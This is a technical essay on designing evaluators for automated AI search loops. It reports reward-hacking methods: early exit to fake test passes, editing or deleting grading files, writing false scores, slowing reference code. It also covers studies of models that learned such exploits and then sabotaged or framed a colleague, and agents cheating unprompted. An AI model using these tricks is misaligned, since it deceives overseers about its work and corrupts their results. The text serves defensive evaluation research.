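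A candidate that exits the process with code zero in step 2 never reaches step 3, and the evaluator records the zero as a pass. Under the reference condition, every assertion runs and a program that solves nothing would fail, so the whole score is condition gain. The candidate doesn't need to change any of the evaluator's files. Exiting early in this way resembles a robot ending its episode by falling over.

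Most of the research on this trick concerns what language models learn from it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known study in 2025. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes its design. The models first learned about three exploits, including the early exit, from their instructions or from synthetic documents in their training data. They then underwent reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the exploits worked. Those that discovered the exploits later misbehaved in unrelated tests. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, this included sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors. Three measures helped: preventing the exploits, making safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that the exploits are acceptable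 (inoculation prompting).

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models. When the instructions described the exploits, all four models learned to use them in most settings, even though the same instructions asked them not to. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In one test, a model could frame a colleague for a violation to expand its own role. In four runs, Olmo models that had learned about the exploits from documents framed the colleague between 15% and 65% of the time, but in most of the other tests the rates of misbehaviour were below 10%.

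In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect with Llama 3.3 70B. Their model could pass by exiting early or by memorising the expected answers. In runs where it learned to cheat, it did so on nearly every problem by the end of training and became more misaligned in other tests. Inoculation prompting prevented most of the increase in misalignment, whereas Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from it.

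These experiments are weak evidence of how often an ordinary search would find the early exit. Most of the models had been told about it. The models also had a strong incentive to use it, because honest success was rare or impossible. Jose and Stastny deliberately used incorrect tests that no honest solution could pass, and Golechha and colleagues chose problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about 5% of them.

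Once a search finds the trick, the trick may spread, because many search loops show high-scoring earlier candidates to the model that writes new ones. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They gave models working on other tasks five passing programs as references, written by a small Gemma model that had learned to exit early. Gemini 3.1 Pro then cheated in 28% of its programs, Claude Opus 5 in 9% and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. Most of the open models almost never copied the trick.

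Hu and colleagues also built a stricter evaluator. It loads the candidate in a separate process, calls the function directly on each test input, and compares each returned value with the correct answer. A program that exits early returns nothing and fails. More generally, an evaluator should treat every test as failed until it has received all the results. A message from the candidate's own process saying that the tests are finished isn't enough, because the candidate could print the message itself.

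A strict evaluator can reject honest programs, so failing it doesn't prove that a program cheated. Hu and colleagues counted a program as a cheat only if it failed the strict evaluator, passed the ordinary one, and contained a known exploit.

### Looking until the result is significant

The decision to stop testing can depend on the results so far. Suppose an evaluator runs a candidate once and stops if it beats the baseline's known average, but otherwise runs it again and averages the two scores. This biases the reported score upward, because the second run partly offsets an unluckily low first score but never a luckily high one. If the candidate is exactly as good as the baseline and its scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, its reported score will be about $0.2\sigma$ too high on average.

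Statisticians call this optional stopping, and it also distorts significance tests. A test at the 5% level finds a difference between two equally good candidates 5% of the time. If the evaluator repeats the test as data come in and stops at the first significant result, each test adds another chance of a false positive. With equally spaced tests, the overall false positive rate is about 8% after two tests, 14% after five, 19% after ten and 32% after fifty. The rate rises by less than 5% per test because each test reuses the earlier data.

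With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is certain. Herbert Robbins, Frank Anscombe and Peter Armitage drew attention to this in the 1950s and early 1960s. The difference between two equally good candidates, measured in standard errors, keeps swinging between positive and negative. After $n$ runs, its largest swings are about $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$, which grows without limit and must eventually cross the fixed threshold of 1.96. This growth is slow, reaching about 2.3 after a million runs, so in practice the false positives come mostly from the first few dozen looks.

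Software can automate the mistake. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* mentions a framework for comparing versions of a product that includes code to stop an experiment as soon as the result is significant. Forecast evaluations have the same problem. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) reports a simulation in which, under optional stopping, common tests at the 5% level wrongly favored one forecaster up to 15% of the time. An AI agent that re-runs a promising training recipe until it clearly beats the old one would make the same mistake.

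One solution is to fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter threshold for each. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe the two-page note in which McPherson explained this to doctors. McPherson calculated that for ten looks at a clinical trial, a threshold of 1.07% on each look keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The same correction works for ten looks at a pair of training recipes, provided the search loop can't add more looks.

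Optional stopping is harmless when the score is a certificate, as in circle packing.

### Does the stopping rule change the evidence?

Statisticians disagree about whether a reader who has all the data also needs to know why the testing stopped. Suppose a candidate beats the baseline on 9 of 12 random problems and loses the last one. If the evaluator planned to run 12 problems, a candidate no better than the baseline would do at least this well 7.3% of the time. If the evaluator planned to stop at the third loss, the figure is 3.3%. The same results are therefore significant at the 5% level only under the second plan.

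The argument for ignoring the plan starts from the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under a given hypothesis. If $\theta$ is the candidate's chance of winning on each problem, the likelihoods under the two plans are

$$220\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3 \quad\text{and}\quad 55\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3.$$

The constants count the possible orders of wins and losses, and they cancel in comparisons between values of $\theta$. Under either plan, the data are 4.8 times as likely if $\theta$ is 0.75 as if it is 0.5. According to the likelihood principle, data with proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence, so the stopping rule is irrelevant. Bayesians usually agree, because they update by multiplying prior probabilities by the likelihood. *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* defends this view.

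*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) gives a strange example of how a p-value can become invalid without any change in the data. A trial of 50 patients has a p-value of 0.1, meaning that a result at least this extreme would occur 10% of the time if the treatment did nothing. The boss hears that the result is promising and orders 30 more patients, but then hears the exact figure and cancels them. The p-value is no longer valid, because the trial would have continued if the first 50 results had been different.

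Frequentists reply that a stopping rule changes how often a procedure goes wrong. In *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), Mayo rejects the idea that stopping rules are only the experimenter's intentions, since these rules alter a test's ability to find errors. In the post *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), Mayo objects that likelihood ratios measure only how well two hypotheses fit the data, not how reliable that comparison is. *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* defends a related argument that if stopping rules don't matter, a very unreliable experiment can still appear to provide strong confirmation.

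For a search loop, the frequentist side has the more useful argument. A loop may apply the same stopping rule to thousands of candidates, so the rule's false-positive rate determines how many useless changes the loop keeps. The example of the cancelled patients is also less persuasive here, because the loop's code specifies what it would have done with other results. If a language model decides when to stop, however, nobody can be sure what it would have done.

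A designer can accept this without giving up the likelihood principle. Backe (1999), in *The Likelihood Principle and the Reliability of Experiments*, argues that the stopping rule matters when someone judges beforehand how reliable an experiment will be. Designing a search loop involves that kind of judgment.

### Anytime-valid tests

Some tests remain valid whenever the evaluator stops. Chugg and colleagues explain them as a bet against the hypothesis that there is no difference. In the 12-problem example, the evaluator starts with $1 and bets on the new candidate each time. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the candidate is no better than the baseline, the average multiplier is 1, so the evaluator can't expect to make money, whenever they stop.

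If $W_n$ is the money after $n$ problems, a result called Ville's inequality says that

$$P\left(W_n \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } n\right) \le \alpha.$$

The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 5%, even if the evaluator checks after every problem and never has to stop. After 9 wins and 3 losses the evaluator has $1.5^9 \times 0.5^3$, or $4.80. That isn't enough to declare a winner, but the evaluator can keep going without any penalty for having looked.

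The $4.80 is also the likelihood ratio of 4.8 from the previous calculation, since the bet and the ratio are the same in simple cases like this. The test is essentially the one Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, as *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out, but without a lower limit at which the evaluator gives up.

Frequentists therefore get a limit on false positives without knowing the stopping rule, and supporters of the likelihood principle get a measure that doesn't depend on why the testing stopped. But the agreement is only partial. When a hypothesis covers a range of values, as many practical ones do, Chugg and colleagues find that only some anytime-valid measures come close to satisfying the strict likelihood principle. Comparing the baseline hypothesis with whichever alternative fits the data best is a common shortcut, but it exaggerates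 the evidence and doesn't protect against optional stopping. Evaluators who bet differently can also get different values from the same data.

The bet is slightly more complicated for the usual noise in training scores, because nobody knows the size of that noise in advance. The t-test is the standard test for this situation, and *Safe Testing* (2019) describes a version that lets the evaluator stop at any time.

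This freedom reduces the tests' power to detect real differences, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) notes in a review of statistical practice. With this bet, the new candidate would need 11 wins out of 12 to reach $20, while an ordinary test planned for exactly 12 problems would require only 10. The planned test is better if the evaluator knows how many runs it can do and has no reason to stop early, but an anytime-valid test is more useful when an agent may stop at any moment.

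Neither kind of test corrects for the number of candidates. If a search makes 1,000 useless changes and tests each with a $20 threshold, up to 50 could pass on average. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, the threshold would have to be $20,000. As with seeds, re-testing only the leaders, with a new bet on each, usually takes less compute.

### Submitting before the limit

A candidate that controls when it stops can still do what the designer wants. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for better harnesses for a language model that fixes software bugs. A harness is the code around the model that runs its commands and collects its answer. If the model ran out of steps, the original harness returned an empty answer, which scored zero even if the model had already edited the right file.

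In one version of the search, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the changes. The resulting harness warns the model shortly before the step or time limit, telling it to stop exploring, make the most likely fix and submit it. The whole system solved 71.6% of a standard set of 500 software problems, up from 61.0%. It isn't clear how much the warning contributed, because the model also had further training and the harness had three other new checks.

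The harness changes when the work stops, but it doesn't cut the checking short as a program that exits early does. Wei and colleagues kept the step limit and the tests fixed, so an early submission still had to pass every test. If users will have a similar budget, the reference conditions should include a fixed step limit and let the candidate decide when to submit, so that any improvement counts towards its merit.

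The benchmark doesn't penalize guessing, since a wrong answer scores zero, the same as an empty one. But a programmer who has to review the fixes might prefer no answer to a rushed one. A small penalty for wrong answers would correct this fault in the scoring rule while still letting the harness control when to stop.

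## Candidates that can edit the evaluator

Most candidates can influence only some of their test conditions, such as the seed or the running time. A candidate with write access to the evaluator can influence all of them, including the rule that turns a result into a score. If the highest possible score is 100, a candidate that records a 100 for itself has a condition gain of $100 - V(x)$, which is largest for the worst candidates. Among candidates that do this, merit and condition gain have a correlation of exactly −1, and the score carries no information about merit. A candidate that doesn't edit the evaluator can't score higher than these, so the loop builds on them.

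### Eurisko and GenProg

Douglas Lenat ran into this problem around 1983 with Eurisko, a program that searched for useful heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each heuristic had a rating, which rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery. Lenat noticed that one heuristic generated by Eurisko had almost the highest possible rating, although it did no useful work. Whenever another heuristic led to a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers.

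Lenat found such tricks hard to prevent. Eurisko's heuristics could modify the program's code, so they could also modify any safeguard in that code. He eventually solved the problem by adding a small protected section that the rest of the program couldn't change.

One candidate's edit can also change other candidates' scores, as happened when the GenProg program deleted the target output files. According to Lehman and colleagues, many perfect scores suddenly appeared after several generations, although the programs were plainly broken. With the files gone, the evaluator had nothing to compare the output with and gave full marks. The other programs had changed nothing, so reading their code would not have revealed the cause.

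Restoring the files before every test would have protected the other programs' scores, and treating a missing target as a failure would have removed the reward for deleting it.

### Two systems without their protection

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*, tested the effect of removing a protection of this kind. In their system, AEvo, an AI agent reads the results of a search, edits the search procedure along the way and decides how many rounds to run before it next steps in. A protective harness lets the agents submit candidates but prevents them from reading the evaluator's code, seeing hidden test data or writing official scores. The task was to make a program run in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated processor.

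The full system completed its 100 rounds without reward hacking and reached 1,138 cycles. Of three runs without the harness, one reached 1,167 cycles, and the other two involved reward hacking and produced no valid result. Three more runs with the harness but without the agent's written guidance involved no reward hacking but produced slower programs, at 1,407 to 2,379 cycles.

The samples are very small. Reward hacking occurred in two of the three runs without the harness and in none of the four with it. Even if the harness had no effect, both cases would fall among the three runs without it about one time in seven. Two cases in three runs are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Removing the harness also took away the organised workspace and the record of past candidates, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of protecting the evaluator.

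*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on a search in which each candidate is a coding agent's harness, meaning its prompts, tools and control code. The score depends on how often the agent's programs work and how often they resist a known attack. When the search ran without an isolated environment and without restoring protected files, the agent targeted the grading file, and the run reported 100% on every measure. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, so the test shows that this can happen but not how often.

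### The cache-policy search

A search can also change code that its designers thought they had locked. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to save memory in language models. A model stores intermediate results for every token of its prompt in a KV cache, and an eviction policy determines which to discard. In the longest run, each policy had to discard 83% of the cache. The score measured how well the model still performed on tasks with long prompts.

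At iteration 1,073 of 1,500, the best policy scored 90.7. At iteration 1,264, a new one scored 95.6, about the same as a model with its full cache, because it was using the full cache. An edit had removed the step that cut the list of tokens down to the ones worth keeping, and the evaluator didn't check the length of the list. The invalid score replaced the valid one as the best result, and the search didn't keep the earlier program.

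The altered function was outside the markers that showed which part of the file the search was meant to edit, but these markers were only comments. The standard prompt in OpenEvolve, the search software, didn't mention them, and the software didn't reject edits outside them, so the language model's edit didn't violate an instruction. Poudel and colleagues recommend stating the limits in the prompt and enforcing them in the code that applies the edits. The run was the only long one they completed, because two others stalled.

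Locking the function would not have been enough. The same fault had appeared in two shorter runs in which the search was free to edit the function. Both policies were supposed to discard 88% of the cache, and both scored 95.6. After Poudel and colleagues restored the missing step, one scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. The condition gains were therefore 27.4 and 68.6 points, and the policies differed in merit by 41 points despite their identical original scores. Counting the tokens would have revealed the fault in all three policies.

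### A fixed core and an editable surface

These cases point to a design with a core that candidates can't change and a surface that the search can edit freely. With such a design, one evaluation might go like this:

1. The evaluator restores its scoring files from saved copies.
2. It copies the candidate into a fresh container, an isolated environment with no network access and no held-out data.
3. It runs the candidate as a separate process, with limits on time and memory that the candidate can't change.
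4. When the candidate finishes or reaches a limit, the evaluator stops the process and collects the output.
5. The evaluator checks the output, calculates the score and writes it to a record that only the evaluator can change.

The full version of Harmony Harness has most of these features. It saves copies of the evaluator, task definitions and tests before each editing step and restores them afterwards. The search can rewrite everything in the agent's harness but nothing that scores it. Some editing steps are allowed to change only certain folders, and the software reverts any changes made elsewhere rather than relying on the prompt to prevent them.

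The agent's harness also contains its own tests, and the search can edit them. Deleting a failing test is the easiest way to pass, so Yu and colleagues reject any new version of the harness that is missing one of its parent's tests.

*HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) calls the two parts an immutable kernel and a mutable surface. A separate evaluator with fixed rules chooses the sample tasks, calculates the scores and runs the significance tests. It also requires a signal that the new code has run, to weed out edits that have no effect. The new code sends this signal itself, so the check is better at catching accidents than cheating.

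HarnessBank also reruns tests when a technical failure spoils them. This is fair if the failures are accidental, but a candidate that could cause a failure whenever it was doing badly would get extra attempts. Giving every candidate the same small number of retries would limit how much it could gain this way.

*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that teaches agents to recognise impossible tasks. The search can change the agent's prompts, memory, internal tools and control code, but the scoring rules, task descriptions, data splits and execution budgets stay fixed. The budgets include a limit of 30 turns per task, so a candidate can't improve its score by giving its agent more turns.

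HERA lets the candidate influence its training tasks. It writes new tasks aimed at the current harness's weaknesses, and adds a batch only if the harness mishandles at least two of the batch's five impossible tasks. Training scores from different rounds are therefore not comparable, so HERA chooses between harnesses on a fixed validation set. It doesn't show those results to the agent that edits the harnesses. The validation set has only 15 pairs of tasks, so a single pair changes the score by 6.7 points, but the final evaluation uses 60 other pairs.

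In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) lets an agent rewrite the harness it runs on, starting from 49 lines of code. The agent can edit everything except the interface that calls the model, executes commands and records each run. In the evaluations, Xu protects the grading tests by adding them to the environment only after the agent has finished. A script searched the records for suspicious behaviour, and other agents reviewed what it flagged but did not confirm any cheating.

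Xu's loop also creates less incentive to cheat, because it doesn't select candidates by score. It accepts any new version that passes some basic engineering checks, such as a limit on added lines. The editing agent does see the scores, so some incentive remains. But harmful edits can survive. With one of the four models Xu tried, the final harness did worse than the original 49-line version.

### Attacking and repairing the tests

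Protecting an evaluator's files doesn't correct mistakes in its logic. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in 1,968 tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal. They told three leading models to pass each test without doing the task, and didn't show them the test code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. Recurring methods included reading answers from unprotected files and replacing system programs that the tests relied on.

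Zhong and colleagues then automated the repairs with three AI agents. A hacker tries to pass a test without doing the task, a fixer changes the test to block the successful attack, and a solver attempts the task honestly under the new test. The cycle repeats up to ten times, or until the hacker fails three times in a row.

The fixer is also a candidate that edits an evaluator, and it could stop every attack by writing a test that no attempt can pass. The loop prevents this by discarding any repair under which the solver's honest attempt fails.

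All three agents used Gemini 3 Flash, except on KernelBench, where a ready-made solution replaced the solver. Zhong and colleagues then attacked the repaired tests with stronger models. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded before and after the repairs.

| Attacker | KernelBench | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told about published exploits | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
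| Claude Opus 4.7, no hints | 61% → 0% | not reported |

The difference is probably due to how the benchmarks are built. The KernelBench tasks in this study share one test program, so a repair found on one task protects the others, and the table's figures come from attacks on a single task. Each Terminal Bench task has its own tests, so a repair to one often doesn't help the others. An evaluator for a single search loop is more like KernelBench, so this kind of hardening is more promising there.

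Letting the hacker read the test code helped it find attacks that others missed. On one KernelBench task, the speedup depends on the running times of both the reference program and the hacker's own program. The hacker slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Hackers that couldn't see the code never found this attack in 49 attempts on the same task.

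The ready-made solution on KernelBench saved time but was a weak check on the fixer. It didn't use one of PyTorch's standard ways of compiling a kernel, so it still passed when the fixer blocked that method along with the real exploits. Legitimate programs that used that method would then have failed.

### How often agents cheat

The hackers in these tests had instructions to cheat, but agents also cheat without such instructions. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Sydney Von Arx that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks.

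Even a much lower rate of cheating could matter in a search, because the loop keeps the highest score and one successful cheat can decide the result. If each of 100 proposals had an independent 1% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one would cheat would be 63%. If each had a 5% chance, it would be more than 99%.

This calculation is only a rough guide, because some searches offer more opportunities to cheat than others, some attempts to cheat fail, and cheating includes more than editing an evaluator. But even a model that seldom cheats may well do so at some point in a long search, so choosing a well-behaved model doesn't remove the need to protect the evaluator.

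### What isolation leaves open

Candidates can interfere with an evaluator even if they can't access its files, because the evaluator has to run them and read their output. If it runs a candidate in its own process, the candidate can change the evaluator's functions in memory, as the GPU kernels that replaced the timer did. Running the candidate in a separate process prevents that, but its output can still mislead the evaluator.

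Yu and colleagues got another false score of 100% with every defence in place. In this version of the search, the model that proposed changes could read the grader's raw error messages, and the loop accepted any change that didn't reduce the share of working programs. The search reported programs that worked and resisted attack for 100% of the 30 tasks, compared with 46.7% for the original harness. Yu and colleagues inspected the programs and found that the code was not secure.

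They blame the acceptance rule, which judged each harness on the same tasks the search was optimizing for. Every candidate faced the same tests, so this was overfitting rather than a condition gain, and a stronger sandbox would not have helped.

Held-out tasks can reveal the problem. Yu and colleagues also tested the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own coding agent. Its security score rose 20 percentage points on the tasks used in the search but did not improve on held-out tasks with unfamiliar types of fault. Harmony Harness gained 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20 on the held-out tasks. Keeping the data splits outside the part that candidates can edit makes this comparison possible.

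The evaluator's feedback also needs limits, because an error message can reveal where hidden data is stored, as the AgenticEvolve audit found. Restricting the evaluator to a short list of standard messages reveals less but makes legitimate debugging harder.

Evaluators should check outputs as strictly as they protect files. Poudel and colleagues now treat a policy that returns the wrong number of tokens as invalid instead of scoring it. However, they relax this rule for policies that keep whole blocks of tokens, where the policy's block-selection code determines the number. The remaining checks require only that the tokens be in range and free of duplicates, so a policy that kept the whole cache would pass. If the search can change the selection code, the evaluator also needs an upper limit on the number of tokens, such as the budget rounded up to the next full block.

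Some results are easy to measure from outside the candidate. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for faster ways to train an image classifier. A script outside the training recipe times each run, so the recipe can't report a false time. The evaluator also rejects any recipe whose classifier is less than 96% accurate, which prevents a recipe from gaining speed by skipping too much of the training.

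In another task from Ning and colleagues, training a small language model, a protected program reads the score from the run's log. Agents can edit much of the training code, so an edit could write a false score to the log without the program detecting it. Ning and colleagues therefore also audit the edits for changes to the evaluator or the log reader.

A safer method is to ignore the reported score, load the trained model in a separate process and test it there. The evaluator would still have to run the candidate's code, because the agents can redesign the model, but it could withhold the answers from that code and compare them with the model's predictions. It would also have to check that the predictions are valid. If the score is bits per byte, for example, the probabilities for the next token must add up to 1. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by giving every possible token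 a probability of 1.

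## Which conditions to fix, randomise, price or leave free

Isolating the evaluator stops candidates from editing it, but the designer still has to decide which test conditions they may influence in other ways. The strictest answer is none. The argument for it has five premises:

1. The designer wants to rank candidates by merit, which is their average score under the reference conditions.
2. A candidate that influences a condition can add a condition gain to its score.
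3. A search loop that keeps the top scorers selects for this gain as well as for merit.
4. Nobody can read the size of the gain off the score, or list in advance every influence that might produce one.
5. Preventing all influence costs less than the errors it avoids.

If all five premises hold, no candidate should influence any condition. The fourth is well supported, since the designers of the cache-policy search thought they had locked the function that the search changed. The fifth premise is the weakest.

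### Objections to the strict rule

Some conditions depend on the candidate's form. When a search varies network size, the designer can't give every network both the same training time and the same number of steps, because each step's duration depends on the network's size. Fixing one makes the other depend on size.

*Evolving LLM fine-tuning hyperparameters with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, a post on a Google forum, describes using AlphaEvolve to tune the settings for further training of a small language model. Every candidate got 200 training steps so that results would be comparable, but candidates could choose the batch size and the maximum length of a training example. The winner doubled the batch size and halved the maximum length, so it trained on 3,200 examples instead of 1,600, with the same maximum number of tokens. Whether that is an unfair advantage or a fair trade depends on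 which resource the user is short of.

According to the post, the LLM "cannot change how a config is scored". That is true only if the evaluator measures the loss on held-out examples of a fixed length. If the candidate's length limit also applied to those examples, the winner was scored on a different test from the other candidates.

The strict rule would also stop candidates from showing a skill the designer may want, such as judging how long to think or train. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a search over the code of AI agents that do machine-learning research. Each agent gets a fixed dollar budget per task for tokens and experiments, and decides how to spend it and which of its solutions to return.

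The original agent put its whole history into every prompt. The final version used a short summary, which made its prompts about seven times shorter on one benchmark and about fifty times shorter on two others. Where cost was the limit, the shorter prompts let it make more attempts. If Srikanth and colleagues had given every agent the same number of attempts, the final version would not have had this advantage.

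A further objection is that a fixed condition favours candidates that suit only that condition. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on AlgoPerf, a contest for training algorithms with a rule meant to prevent this. An entry's time on a standard task counts only if the entry takes no more than four times as long as the fastest on a held-out variant of the task. On one task, five of the 11 algorithms in the main division lost their score under this rule. They had taken 2.4 to 3.6 times as long as the fastest on the standard task, so some of them may simply have been slow.

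These objections still allow a weaker rule. A candidate may influence a condition if the designer has decided beforehand that the influence counts towards merit. The designer can fix, randomise or price any other condition, or leave it free and re-test the winner.

### Fix the condition

The evaluator can fix a condition at one value for every candidate, such as the five minutes of training in autoresearch. If that value is the reference condition, the condition gain is zero.

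In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) measured how much fixing the evaluation conditions can help. They ran AI agents on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. In one version, each agent chose its own validation data and reported its own score. In the other, the researchers split the data once, hid the validation labels and scored every solution in a separate container.

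After 24 hours, the agents' average percentile rank against the human entrants was 56.8 with self-reported scores and 71.8 with the fixed evaluation. After 72 hours, the figures were 56.3 and 76.0. Elsewhere the paper puts the gains slightly lower, at 13.0 and 18.4 points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the lower ranks with self-reported scores to lucky splits and bugs, including evaluation code that gave a perfect score on any data and so ended further progress. Because they changed the splits, the hiding of labels and the scoring together, we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from fixing the splits.

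Fixing a condition fails when the fixed value is unrepresentative or when candidates can recognise it, as Ofria's organisms did. It also fails, without obvious signs, when the designer fixes one unit of a resource and leaves another open, as in the fine-tuning example.

### Draw the condition after submission

The evaluator can instead wait until the candidate's code is final and then draw the condition $c$ from the reference distribution $Q$. Since $c$ no longer depends on $x$,

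$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim Q}[S(x,c)\mid x] = V(x),$$

so the average condition gain is zero, and the candidate can't prepare for one particular value.

SMT-COMP, a yearly contest for programs that decide whether logical formulas can be satisfied, has used a random seed generated after entries closed. In one year's timetable, final entries were due on 27 June and the seed came from the opening value of a New York Stock Exchange index on 30 June, so entrants couldn't know it in advance and the organisers couldn't choose it.

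Some conditions need controls other than randomness. Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, also fix a time limit, disguise the formulas so that programs can't recognise them, and stop programs from reading files they saved in earlier runs.

Drawing conditions at random adds noise. With fresh seeds, a search loop can still keep a candidate because it got an easy draw. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, examined this problem using data from an earlier study. In that study, a search used either the same validation splits for all candidates or new random splits for each. They looked for overtuning, where a search ends with a worse candidate than one that had led earlier.

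Across all settings, new splits raised the odds of overtuning by about 4%. But when each candidate had only one split and the metric was ROC AUC (how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones), new splits lowered the odds by about 23%, and the search ended closer to the best candidate it had tried. In that same setting, the gap between the winner's validation and test scores grew by 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. Presumably the winner's score contained more luck, while the search no longer favoured candidates that suited one split. Randomising can therefore improve the choice of winner but make its reported score less accurate.

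### Charge for it

Charging lets a candidate use more of a resource if the improvement is worth the cost. The evaluator ranks candidates by

$$J(x) = S(x) - \lambda C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ is the compute used and $\lambda$ is its price in points per unit.

Suppose candidate A scores 80 after one GPU-hour and candidate B scores 86 after four. At a price of 1 point per hour, A gets 79 and B gets 82, so B wins. At 3 points per hour, A gets 77 and B gets 74, so A wins. The ranking flips where $80-\lambda = 86-4\lambda$, which gives $\lambda = 2$. In general, the flip comes at

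$$\lambda^* = \frac{S_B - S_A}{C_B - C_A},$$

the number of extra points that B gets for each extra hour.

The designer therefore needs to know the price, and users may disagree about it. The designer can instead report the score-cost frontier. A candidate is on the frontier if no other candidate matches or beats it on both score and cost. A and B are both on it, and each user can choose between them.

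The frontier can also contain candidates that do not rank first at any price. Suppose candidate C scores 81 after two hours. It beats A only if the price is below 1 point per hour, and B only if the price is above 2.5, so it cannot beat both at the same price. But someone with exactly two hours would want C, and a search that ranked candidates by one price would discard it.

Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, part of the guide for AlphaEvolve users, describes both approaches. An evaluator can combine its measurements into one weighted score, or return them separately and let AlphaEvolve maintain the frontier. The guide advises using no more than three to five separate measurements, because with too many, almost every program is unbeaten on at least one and the search loses direction. Users can also limit one quantity, optimise another, and repeat the search at several limits.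 With a limit of two hours, that method would find C.

A price works properly only if every candidate can respond to it. The two training recipes have losses of $3.0+1/\sqrt{t}$ and $3.1+1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ hours, and a price of 0.0625 per hour is added to each loss. If the better recipe has to stop after one hour while the worse one trains for four, their totals are 4.06 and 3.85, so the worse one still wins. If both can choose how long to train, both do best at four hours. Their totals are then 3.75 and 3.85, so the better recipe wins by 0.1, which is the real difference between them.

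A penalty for resource use also has to cover the resource that candidates would otherwise use without penalty. In AlgoPerf's self-tuning division, the time an algorithm spends tuning itself counts as training time. Only one entry beat the baseline in that division, by about 8%, which suggests that uncounted tuning is a large hidden advantage in ordinary comparisons.

Some penalties have no effect. The final AIDE² agent subtracted a penalty from unusually high scores to avoid picking a solution that had scored well by luck. The penalty did not change how the solutions ranked, and when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the runs, they found that it had never changed the agent's choice.

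### Leave it free and re-test the winner

The policy that takes the least work is to let candidates set the condition during the search, then run the winner under reference conditions and report that result. This corrects the winner's score, but the search will still have chosen that winner using scores from conditions the candidates set.

Suppose one candidate has a merit of 70 and no condition gain, and another has a merit of 60 and a condition gain of 20. The loop keeps the second, which scores 80, and builds on it. A re-test correctly gives the winner 60, but by then the loop has dropped the better candidate without exploring its descendants.

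Schneider and colleagues measure these two errors separately. The first is the gap between the winner's validation score and its test score. The second, test regret, is the gap in test performance between the winner and the best candidate the search tried. A re-test removes the first error from the report but not the second.

Their data from seven earlier studies suggest that the second error is usually small but sometimes serious. About 60% of runs had no overtuning. In about 10%, overtuning was severe, meaning that the final choice was worse than the configuration the search had started from, although an earlier leader had been better. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs where tuning had barely improved anything. They also varied widely between studies. One study had almost no overtuning, while two others had severe overtuning in more than 15% of runs.

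Re-testing a shortlist recovers some of the loss if the loop has stored the candidates, but the list may need to be long. In the earlier model, where condition gain varies twice as much as merit, the best of 100 candidates would on average rank about 21st by score, so a shortlist of five would usually miss it. Picking the best of the shortlist is another round of selection, so the published score should come from one more test on fresh conditions.

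AIDE² offers a mild example from practice. Srikanth and colleagues tested the final agent and an agent that had led earlier on four outside benchmarks, and the earlier one did better on two. The differences may be partly noise, but re-testing only the final agent would not have revealed them.

### A cheap signal to steer, a protected test to certify

*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research should use an easily obtained signal to steer the search and a protected test to decide whether a result counts as a discovery, rather than one score for both.

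Their model is fuzz testing, which looks for bugs by feeding a program thousands of odd inputs. Few inputs cause a crash, so the fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches and builds on inputs that reach new parts. A separate check determines whether there is a bug, since reaching new code doesn't prove there is one.

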